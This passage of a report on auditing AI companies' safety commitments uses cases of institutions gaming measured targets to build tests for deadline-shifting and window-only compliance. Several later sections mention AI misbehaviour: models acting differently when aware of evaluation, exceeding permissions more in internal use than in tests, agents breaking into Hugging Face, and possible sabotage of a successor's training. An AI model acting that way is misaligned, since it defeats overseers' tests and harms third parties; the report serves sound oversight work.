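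Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke examined how the agencies used those 90 days in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), and they give the main figures in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues. An agency's best strategy was to close a trainee's file as soon as that person had a job and to keep everyone else's open until the 90th day, and the records fit that strategy. The agencies reported an employment rate of 58.3%. The rate would have been 47.0%, or 11.3 percentage points lower, if they had recorded each trainee's employment on the last day of training.

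At the end of the financial year, agencies also had to choose whether to close the files of people who had finished training but were still out of work, or carry those files into the next year. Suppose an agency must reach 60%. It has closed 100 files, and 66 of those people have jobs. It can close 10 more files for people without jobs and still pass, since 66 ÷ 110 is exactly 60%. An agency far above the standard can close all such files and still pass. An agency that has already failed can also close them all, since this does no further harm to its result this year and keeps them out of next year's. Courty and Marschke found roughly this pattern. Among people who finished training in the last three months of the year without a job, agencies closed files sooner when they were doing either very well or very badly against the standard.

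Testing for moved work in AI commitments means recording the day staff finished each evaluation as well as the day the company reported it, because only the finish date shows when the work happened. A company just short of its target has a reason to hold back an awkward result until the next reporting period. One that has clearly missed its target has a reason to report all its bad news at once, which makes the following period look like an improvement.

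The agencies' timing choices harmed training as well as changing the reported figures. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June had smaller gains in later earnings. Gains were also smaller at agencies that did more strategic timing. Courty and Marschke read the June result as a sign that staff were managing the figures in time they would otherwise have put into training.

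Software companies face a similar cost. Their sales staff typically earn a percentage of what they sell, and the percentage rises steeply with their total for the quarter. A typical schedule, according to the blog post *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), pays 5% to someone who sells $500,000 of software and 8% to someone who sells $1 million. If the rate applies to everything sold in the quarter, two $500,000 deals earn the salesperson $50,000 in total when signed in separate quarters and $80,000 when signed in the same one. Moving one signature therefore earns the salesperson an extra $30,000, although the employer sells nothing more.

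Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured what this did to prices at one large software company. The data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, worth about $350,000 each on average (Kwak 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*). For every deal, Larkin calculated how the salesperson's pay would have changed if it had closed one quarter earlier or later. He then estimated the extra discount the salesperson gave to get the customer to sign in the quarter that paid the salesperson more. These discounts cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

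It is less certain that the commission scheme was a mistake. Kwak points out that it may also have made staff work harder, which could be worth more than the discounts cost. A reader with 25 years in the industry replied to his article that the main cause was managers chasing quarterly figures, since a salesperson could rarely approve a discount above 30% alone. It is just as hard to tell who is responsible for a surge in June evaluations, because the testers may have been following a schedule that executives set for their own reasons.

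A company that moves safety tests forward may test less thoroughly, just as the software company accepted lower prices. The evaluator should therefore check how long each test took. Suppose the invented company normally runs 10 evaluations a month at 40 hours each, for a total of 400 hours, but in June ran 22 at 20 hours each, for a total of 440. The number of evaluations more than doubled while testing time rose by a tenth, so most of the apparent excess came from spending less time on each evaluation.

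Joel Slemrod, an economist who studied how Americans responded to the tax reforms of the 1980s, proposed a general ranking of such responses. The timing of transactions responds most readily to incentives, followed by financial and accounting choices, such as the form in which people take their income. Decisions about how much to work, save or invest respond least. The difficulty of making each change largely explains the order. An executive can easily exercise a stock option in December instead of January, but working more or less permanently means changing a career.

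Rescheduling three evaluations also costs much less than paying a permanent team, so a timing shift is the first explanation to test when activity jumps at a deadline. The calculation is still needed, because Slemrod's ranking comes from taxpayers, who could often choose their dates freely. A company can't move up the final test of a model it hasn't finished training, and it can't do much extra work in June if its specialist testers are fully booked.

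### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025, the opening of the Paris summit, to publish a safety framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of who has done so, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version marked xAI's framework as a draft and named Nvidia among the companies that had not published one. By December 2025, METR listed Nvidia's framework and no longer called xAI's a draft.

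The table gives the month in which each signatory first published a framework. An asterisk marks the four companies that joined after May 2024 and so had less time.

| Signatory | First framework | Distance from the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 17 months before |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 14 months before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 months before |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | 6 to 8 months before |
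| Magic* | Mid-2024 | 6 to 8 months before |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Same month |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Same month |
| G42 | February 2025 | Same month |
| Meta | February 2025 | Same month |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Same month |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version in August 2025 | Same month for the draft, 6 months after for the fuller version |
| Nvidia* | 2025, after METR's early list | After |
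| 01.AI* | None by December 2025 | At least 10 months after |
| Inflection AI | None by December 2025 | At least 10 months after |
| MiniMax* | None by December 2025 | At least 10 months after |
| Mistral AI | None by December 2025 | At least 10 months after |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | At least 10 months after |
| Zhipu AI | None by December 2025 | At least 10 months after |
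| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance only | No framework for severe risks by December 2025 |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI only | Depends on the counting rule |

The evaluator can't calculate the shift share from these dates, because the calculation requires an activity that a company repeats, so that a surge in one month can leave a gap in another. A company publishes its first framework only once, so if Microsoft brought its publication forward from May to February, no dip will appear in May. The evaluator can instead look at the spread of delays, meaning how long before or after the due date each company acted.

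Of the original 16 signatories, four published before the deadline month, six published during it if xAI's draft counts, and six had no general framework for severe risks by the end of 2025. The median delay is zero months, even if xAI's date is August, but the median does not reflect how late the six companies without a framework are. An average that excluded them would make the group look better as more companies failed to publish. The report therefore needs to show the full distribution of delays, with the unfinished cases marked as "at least" a given number of months late.

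In the eight months between the Seoul summit and the end of January 2025, Naver was the only original signatory to publish its first framework. Six companies then published in February. The deadline, or the summit held on the same date, very probably affected when these six published.

It is much harder to say whether the companies would have published at all without the deadline. Some may have finished earlier and waited for the summit, where a new framework would get attention. Others may have rushed out a document planned for the summer, and some might never have written one otherwise. All of these companies would have a publication date in February, and so would a company that needed nine months to write a careful policy and finished on time, as the commitment asked. Dated internal drafts, or minutes of the meeting that approved the framework, would help to distinguish these cases.

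A comparison group would help too, as it did with the cars. If similar developers that hadn't signed anything at Seoul published comparable frameworks a few months later, the commitment probably brought publication forward by only those few months. California's later law, SB 53, complicates the comparison because it would eventually have required some signatories to write a framework anyway. But Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes that law as built around the companies' voluntary frameworks. Without Seoul, legislators might have had fewer frameworks to build on, so it would be wrong to assume that the legal duty would have come regardless.

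Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before anyone signed at Seoul, so the February deadline can't explain them. It may have influenced later revisions, which would need a separate entry with their own dates.

The cluster also doesn't measure the quality of the documents. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organisation, ran a tracker that graded the 16 original signatories on what they had published. On 19 February 2025 it announced that ten of them had not publicly met all parts of the commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had each published a document that month. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. Ten of the 16 companies had published a document, counting xAI's draft, but on the watchdog's reading six had met every part of the commitment.

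METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) shows a similar gap between publishing a framework and specifying its contents. In its December 2025 version, METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the 12 published policies, but none in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. A rule that counts only policies with such thresholds would exclude all three companies, whenever they published. However, the Seoul text asks for thresholds of risk, which a company could argue it had defined in some other way.

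Whether xAI met the deadline depends on what counts as a framework. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's monitoring, says the February document consisted largely of placeholders and the more complete version came in August, six months late. The August version contained definite limits, including one on how often a model may lie in a test. In xAI's favor, it had labelled the February document a draft. If any published framework counts, xAI met the deadline and improved its document later, but if the framework has to contain the thresholds and measures that the Seoul text describes, xAI deferred the work by six months. The second reading fits the purpose of the commitment better, since placeholders give outsiders almost nothing to check, but the record should keep both dates.

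Once a framework is in force, the shift share can be used again, because the company should be running evaluations under it repeatedly. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the 12 policies. To apply the test to one of these policies, an outsider would need a list of the company's evaluations over at least a year, with the date, model version and hours spent for each, and the planned and actual release dates of the models. A company that wants credit for a lasting change could publish that list without revealing the content of its evaluations.

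## Testing for compliance that appears only while it is measured

The shift share can't detect compliance that appears only in the measurement window, because staff aren't doing later months' work early and activity never falls below the baseline. To detect it, the evaluator has to compare practice inside the window with practice just outside it.

### Comparing practice inside and outside the window

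The basic measure is the difference between two rates:

window gap = compliance rate inside the window − compliance rate outside it

Suppose a company has promised to test every model version before its own staff start using it, and an assessor announces a review of April to June. According to its logs, the company tested 10 of 20 versions (50%) from January to March, 18 of 20 (90%) from April to June, and 10 of 20 (50%) from July to September. The window gap is therefore 40 percentage points.

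The evaluator should keep the months before the window separate from the months after it. If the company had tested 17 of 20 versions (85%) from July to September, the review would probably have caused a change that lasted at least for a while. Averaging that rate with the 50% from the start of the year would hide the change and give a misleading gap of 22.5 points.

A gap can also have an innocent cause. Perhaps the spring versions were small updates that took an hour to test. A comparison group helps here, such as a second division whose tests a computer logs all year, so that April means nothing special to its staff. If that division tested 80% of its versions in spring and 75% in the months on either side, about 5 points of the first division's gap are probably seasonal:

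measurement effect = window gap − gap in a comparable group with no special window

In the example, that leaves 40 − 5 = 35 points.

If measurement drives the behaviour, the gap should also close when staff can't tell whether the window is open, or when it is always open. But a gap of zero doesn't by itself mean that compliance is high. The invented company would have no gap whether it tested 90% of versions all year or only 50%, so the evaluator should always report the rates inside and outside the window alongside the gap.

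### Hospitals and ambulances

English hospitals in the early 2000s had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The government published a star rating for each hospital trust, and managers of trusts with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. In official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004.

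Some of the methods could not have lasted all year. Bevan and Hood report in *What's measured is what matters* that surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, found that hospitals widely brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring waiting times. Using extra staff causes no later dip in the figures. Surgeons have to fit the cancelled operations in later, which causes a dip in the surgical figures but not in the emergency department's.

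The union's surveys show what hospitals did, but not how much longer patients waited after the measured period ended. In 2002/03, official figures showed 139 of 158 trusts seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in an independent survey said they had been through that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the patients' figure 77%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited. They may also count time that the hospital didn't, since some hospitals kept patients queuing outside in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Even so, the eight-point rise in the patients' figure suggests that waits did get shorter, though the official figures overstated how short they were.

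The target for ambulances was to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before the star ratings, some ambulance services managed only 40%. By the end of 2002–03 the worst managed nearly 70%. Comparing the number of response times just inside the limit with the number just outside it helps show whether the improvement was real. If crews were simply driving faster, the number of calls at each response time would tail off fairly smoothly past eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times, which produced a spike at eight minutes followed by a drop. Staff at these services had altered the records of late arrivals without reaching the patients any sooner.

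Officials judged waits for planned operations on a single date, the end of March. On that date in 2003, almost no patient in England had officially been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. This is good evidence that the ratings changed something, but a count on one date can't show whether the queue grew again in April. An evaluator of any such drive should compare the March figures with those for April and May, and make the same comparison for years without a drive, because hospital demand varies with the season.

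The nearest thing to a check outside the measurement window came from the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, which made spot checks at 41 trusts between June and November 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could say how much of the improvement was genuine. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) concluded that they had not and argued that they had brought real improvements in care. The two positions are compatible, since a hospital can shorten its waits and exaggerate the improvement in the same year.

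Michael Barnett and colleagues compared patients admitted to American hospitals during unannounced inspections with patients admitted in the weeks before and after, and found slightly fewer deaths among those admitted during inspections. Hospitals can't prepare for a surprise inspection by bringing in extra staff, but staff still know that someone is watching once the inspectors arrive.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

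The clearest evidence comes from air quality monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether each county meets national limits on particles in the air. To save money, it lets many sites measure only every sixth day. It publishes each year's measurement schedule in advance, so anyone can look up which days count.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning to compare particle levels on monitored and unmonitored days. The data covered 2001 to 2013 and the areas around 1,193 sites in 563 counties, where monitoring took place every sixth day. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another, and it is hard to think of anything other than the monitoring schedule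 that would lower pollution every sixth day.

Zou then looked at places where the calendar should not matter. He found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but had no legal limit to meet. He also followed 490 sites that closed. The gap around them was about 2.1% while they were operating and disappeared after they closed.

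The gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored, while it hardly changed on the other days. Polluters had been holding back on monitored days without making up for it later, so a shift-share calculation would have found little or no shifting. Pollution was at its normal level on unmonitored days and dropped briefly on monitored ones, much as it did in Beijing during the 2008 Olympics.

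The 1.6% gap is an average, and its size varied with recent pollution. The gap was more than 7% after a month in which a county's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit, but there was none when the level had recently been well below it. An evaluator of AI commitments who averages over all of a company's reviews could miss a similar effect, so the reviews the company was in danger of failing should be examined most closely.

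It is less certain who was responsible. The EPA penalises counties, and no single factory controls a county's air. Zou found that local governments were about 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when monitors were running. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data, and a warning may do some good on any day. Still, it suggests that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

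### Remedies and what they cost

Averaging a measure over the whole period greatly reduces how much one good day can improve the result. The usual corporate example is a bank whose regulator looks at its balance sheet only on the last day of the year. The bank can let some short-term lending lapse for that day, renew it in January, and appear smaller and safer than it normally is. In 2024 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures to judge how much damage the failure of a very large bank would do.

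An average helps only if it includes days that would otherwise go unmonitored. The main American limits on fine particles already applied to three-year averages, but at many sites those averages covered only every sixth day, and polluters polluted less on those days. Averages can also conceal a single serious lapse. A company that tests 99 of 100 model versions has a 99% testing rate, even if the untested version is the most capable model it has ever built.

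Random assessment dates prevent a company from timing its compliance to a known schedule. The EPA considered them but chose a fixed cycle because random sampling would have cost more to administer. Bevan and Hood still recommend randomness, and compare it with speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. The assessor can publish the method for drawing dates beforehand and the dates afterwards, so nobody has to trust a secret process. An AI company's staff must have their records ready on any day, and the assessor needs people free to start at short notice.

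Checking more often is a cheaper compromise. Around sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. He still found a response at such sites when they were far from any daily monitor, so checking twice as often reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

Continuous measurement leaves no unmonitored days to exploit, but it is more expensive. According to 1993 EPA figures, a site cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 on the six-day cycle. Moving all of the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily measurement would have added about $12 million to a national bill of $48 million. Daily schedules can also have gaps, because the party being monitored often runs the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local monitors tended to be off on days when the authorities had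 forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. A log of AI safety tests therefore needs to record every interruption and the reason for it, and the evaluator should check whether the interruptions coincide with awkward moments such as the last week before a launch.

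The satellite and the patient survey worked because neither the polluters nor the hospitals controlled them. Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee this independence. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities where outside firms operated the pollution monitors. Cities also gave other contracts to the firms assigned to them, and recorded pollution dropped noticeably around the time those contracts were signed. A real clean-up could explain some of the drop, but the firms could also have lowered the readings to avoid upsetting a customer. An evaluator who relies on an outside measure of an AI company should find out what else the company buys from the measure's producer.

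### Tests before release and checks during internal use

Public release is the most common measurement window for AI models. Companies run their fullest tests around a launch, publish the results with the model, and expect journalists and officials to read them. By then, staff may have been using the model for weeks, sometimes with access to the company's own code and systems.

Suppose a company finishes 12 model versions in a year. It releases 4 and tests all of them before release, but tests only 2 of the 8 that just its staff use. The testing rates are 100% and 25%, a gap of 75 percentage points. If the company promised only to test models before public release, it has kept its promise, and the gap measures how much the promise leaves out. If it promised to test every version before use, it has broken that promise at least six times. There may be more violations, because staff could also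 have used the 4 released versions before they were tested. The evaluator can tell only if the log includes when staff first used each version.

The gap matters because serious incidents can happen inside it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, adds that a model could do harm within the company before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use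 a model, and testing the model alone does not assess those procedures. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it sells and conducts this kind of work, but the July break-in supports the conclusion.

OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions before deployment. For GPT-5, these covered deception and skills such as hacking and working alone for long periods. Such evaluations narrow the gap in measurement, but their timing still depends on a planned launch.

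METR has tried assessing companies on a schedule that isn't tied to launches, so a company can't avoid assessment by releasing nothing that month. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. The companies knew about the assessment and approved which private information METR could disclose, so it was closer to a scheduled inspection than a surprise one.

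The model's own behaviour can also differ inside and outside a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how it behaves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results mean much outside the test setting. The same subtraction applies to the model's behaviour. If a model exceeds its permissions in 1 of 1,000 test tasks and in 12 of 1,000 similar tasks during ordinary internal use, the test has missed most of the problem. The staff may have followed every procedure, so the finding counts against the test rather than the company's honesty.

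Somebody also has to read the records of internal use, and continuous logs are of limited help to an assessor who has only a week to do it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site in total when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

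### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

One way to keep measuring compliance is to place outside evaluators inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to doing this. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match the commitment and promised "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

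On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would be able to watch models during training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. It also said many details were still unsettled.

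Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

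Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI. The details come from Apollo Research, Mother Jones, Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

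| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Defined areas of training, evaluation and internal use |
| Closed to the team | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
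| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on the work |

Within five weeks of its promise, Anthropic had largely fulfilled it for METR, but its other evaluators have less access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons. In mid-October, Faculty's work was also at an early stage, with more limited access than METR's. The statement "Anthropic has embedded evaluators with employee-like access"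 was therefore true of only one team in October.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman described. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Its post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models, among other things. That is far more access than most outside testers have had.

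OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord and do not satisfy Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the accord calls for an independent evaluator and does not mention employee-like access. A compliance record should therefore list the two promises separately and give them different results.

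Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chooses its evaluators. It pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a deadline of 15 December 2026 for the company to publish a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, including who should fund them.

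Staff may behave differently around an embedded team, even one with full access, because they know it is there. One measure under discussion in October was to have company employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked. That might prevent leaks, but the company would also learn which records the evaluators were examining, which would reduce the benefit of an unannounced check.

Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are also a measurement window, with an end date that everyone involved knows. METR's two assessments at OpenAI concentrate on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, so the smaller runs fall outside the window even during the assessments. An evaluator can make the comparison described at the start of this section by requesting the same monitoring records for the smaller runs and for the months after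 Apollo Research leaves, then calculating how they differ from the records inside each window.

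## Separating one-off measures from continuing practice

An evaluator needs records from both inside and outside a measurement window to compare practice in the two periods, but often only the result at the deadline is available. The evaluator can still ask which parts of that result the company would have to produce again to match it next time. European officials ask this about government budgets every year, and their method applies fairly well here.

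### Taking one-offs out of a government's budget

The European Union limits its members' budget deficits, and the best-known limit is 3% of national output (GDP). A government close to the limit can sell an office block in December to meet it that year, but it can't sell the same block again the next year. The European Commission's *Specifications on the implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) defined one-off and temporary measures as those with a passing effect that brings no sustained change in the public finances. Its examples included asset sales, tax amnesties and the emergency costs of natural disasters.

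The European Commission's *Vade Mecum on the Stability & Growth Pact* (2019) gives the calculation that removes them. With every amount as a percentage of GDP, it is:

structural balance = reported balance − (ε × output gap) − one-off measures

The output gap is what the economy produces minus what it could produce at its normal level, so it is negative in a slump. ε is how strongly the budget reacts to that gap, and it averages 0.5 across the EU. The first subtraction removes the effect of good or bad economic times, and the second removes one-off measures.

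Suppose a government takes over a telephone company's pension fund. It immediately receives the fund's assets, worth 1.5% of GDP, and promises to pay the pensions for decades. The economy is 2% below its normal level in both years, and nothing else changes.

| % of GDP | Year of the transfer | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported balance | −2.8 | −4.3 |
| Effect of the slump (0.5 × −2) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
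| One-off revenue from the transfer | +1.5 | 0 |
| Structural balance | −3.3 | −3.3 |

The government passes the 3% test in the first year and fails it in the second, although its finances barely change. They get slightly worse because it now has to pay pensions, which the table leaves out.

Portugal did this on a large scale in 2011. Its rescue programme set a deficit target of 5.9% of GDP, but spending overruns put the target out of reach. The government then moved part of the banks' pension funds into the state system. According to the European Commission, the transfer was worth 3.5% of GDP and brought the deficit down to about 4%, so without it the deficit would have been about 7.5%. The government openly called the transfer "a one-off revenue item" in a letter to the International Monetary Fund. In its *Council Implementing Decision*, the Council of the European Union accepted the transfer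 as an exceptional buffer and told Portugal to look for permanent measures as well.

The Commission also found that Portugal's underlying budget, which excludes interest payments, the business cycle and one-offs, had improved by 3.5% of GDP that year, so Portugal had not relied on one-offs alone. The same result can include both a large one-off and a large real improvement, and the adjustment is useful because it separates them.

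### Deciding what counts as a one-off

Subtracting one-off measures is easy once someone has decided which measures count as one-off. The European Commission published five principles for that decision, and most of them suit safety commitments.

A one-off measure must be temporary by its nature. Announcing a tax as temporary does not make it a one-off, and neither does revenue that varies from year to year qualify. Officials normally disregard measures below 0.1% of GDP as too small. They also presume that when a government chooses to do something that increases the deficit, the change is permanent. This presumption is deliberately one-sided, because governments would otherwise describe their extra spending as temporary.

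An evaluator of AI companies could adopt the same presumption. If a company reduced its testing and called the reduction temporary, the evaluator would record the lower level as the company's current practice until the company restored the earlier level.

An evaluator can also identify one-offs without judging each measure separately. *Accounting for One-off Operations when Assessing Underlying Fiscal Positions*, an OECD working paper covering nine countries, treated departures from the trend in certain government transfers as one-offs. This method works even when a government discloses little about individual measures, but an ordinary bad year can look like a one-off. A company's testing record is short and uneven, so the case-by-case method is probably better for AI commitments, provided that the evaluator publishes a list of what it subtracted.

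Under the Council of the European Union's *Specifications on the Implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025), the EU's main indicator is now the growth of a government's spending after several deductions, which still include one-off measures.

In the earlier invented example, the company tested all six of its new models by June, three of them through an outside firm whose contract then ended. Its reported rate is 100%. Without the one-off contract, the rate is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%, which is a better guess at the chance that the next model will be tested. Both figures belong in the record because the three outside tests did take place.

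### European governments near the limit

Koen and van den Noord (2004), in *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, provide evidence on how often organisations use one-off measures when a target is close. They list the known cases of one-off measures and what they call creative accounting in 15 EU countries from 1993 to 2003. Creative accounting here means unorthodox bookkeeping that improves the reported deficit or debt while leaving the government about as rich as before. The table shows some of the larger cases, using the balances that governments first reported.

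| Country and year | Reported balance (% of GDP) | One-offs (% of GDP) | Balance without them (% of GDP) | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2003 | +0.2 | 1.9 | −1.7 | Pension transfer from the telephone company Belgacom |
| Italy, 2003 | −2.4 | 1.7 | −4.1 | Tax amnesties, property sales |
| Portugal, 2002 | −2.7 | 1.7 | −4.4 | Tax amnesty, sale of telephone lines |
| Portugal, 2003 | −2.8 | 2.3 | −5.1 | Sale of unpaid tax claims, postal pension transfer |

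Italy and Portugal would have broken the 3% limit without these measures. Belgium would not have, so the limit can't be the whole explanation there.

Across the full sample, governments whose deficit before one-off measures was above 3% used them in 38 of 63 cases (60%), compared with 33 of 102 (32%) for those below 3%. The contrast is suggestive, but part of it results from the method. Koen and van den Noord calculated the earlier deficit by adding the measures back, so a government that used a big one moved itself towards the higher group. They acknowledge this and try a different explanation, the strength of a finance ministry's control over the budget. Italy, with the weakest control, used such measures in 8 of 11 years, and Britain, with the strongest, used them in 2 of 11.

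The one-offs on the list also differ in what follows them, and some reverse. Finland improved its 1994 balance by 1.3% of GDP by postponing tax refunds that it still owed, which is a deferral in this report's terms. In 1998 Greece changed how often it collected corporate income tax and so received thirteen months' worth in one year. This raised that year's revenue without any company owing more tax for a normal year.

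Other one-off measures have lasting effects. A government that sells a badly run asset receives the sale price once, but may collect a little more tax every year if the new owner runs it better. A tax amnesty can bring people into the tax system for good, but people can also learn to wait for the next one. Italy had some form of amnesty or settlement in seven of the eleven years. Repeating a one-off measure that often can make yearly revenue look steady, even though the revenue depends on a new decision each time.

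Koen and van den Noord accept that one-offs can be useful, since allowing them lets a government respond to a shock without breaking a rigid rule. They object to one-offs that governments document poorly or use year after year in place of real reform, and they suggest that governments announce large ones in advance. For a safety commitment, that would mean a company writing "three of these six tests were done under a contract that has ended" in the report itself.

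### Improvements paid for somewhere else

A result can also last and still be partly an illusion. Easterly (1999), in *When is fiscal adjustment an illusion?*, argues that a cut in the deficit is illusory when it leaves the government's net worth, its assets minus its debts, unchanged. If an outside body forces a government to borrow less, it can stop building up assets or take on obligations that the deficit figure doesn't include. For instance, it might let its roads decay, which lowers the deficit but leaves more repairs to pay for later. Easterly tested this on countries with IMF and World Bank programmes and on countries preparing to join the euro, and concluded that their adjustment was at least partly an illusion.

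Company managers say they would do much the same. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal questioned financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). A large majority said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Many would delay a new project even if that somewhat reduced the company's value. Because the executives were describing what they would do, their answers can't show how often it happens.

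Sugata Roychowdhury looked for the traces in company accounts, in *Earnings Management through Real Activities Manipulation* (2006). The part of his method that matters here has three steps:

1. Predict each company's normal spending on research, advertising and administration from its previous year's sales, using companies in the same industry and year.
2. Subtract the prediction from what the company spent.
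3. Compare companies that only just avoided reporting a loss with the rest.

The companies that had only just avoided a loss spent unusually little. They also appeared to offer discounts to bring in sales and to produce more goods than they needed, which spreads fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each one sold. This doesn't prove intent in any single company, since a firm with thin profits may have good reasons to economise.

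The safety equivalent is a company that meets a testing target by taking staff away from less visible safety work. Suppose its safety staff normally spend 400 hours a month on evaluations and 200 on maintaining the systems that monitor models in use. In June they spend 560 and 40. Evaluation hours have risen by 40%, but total safety hours are still 600. The shift share would not detect this, and if the company kept the new split, even a check a year later would show no drop in evaluation hours.

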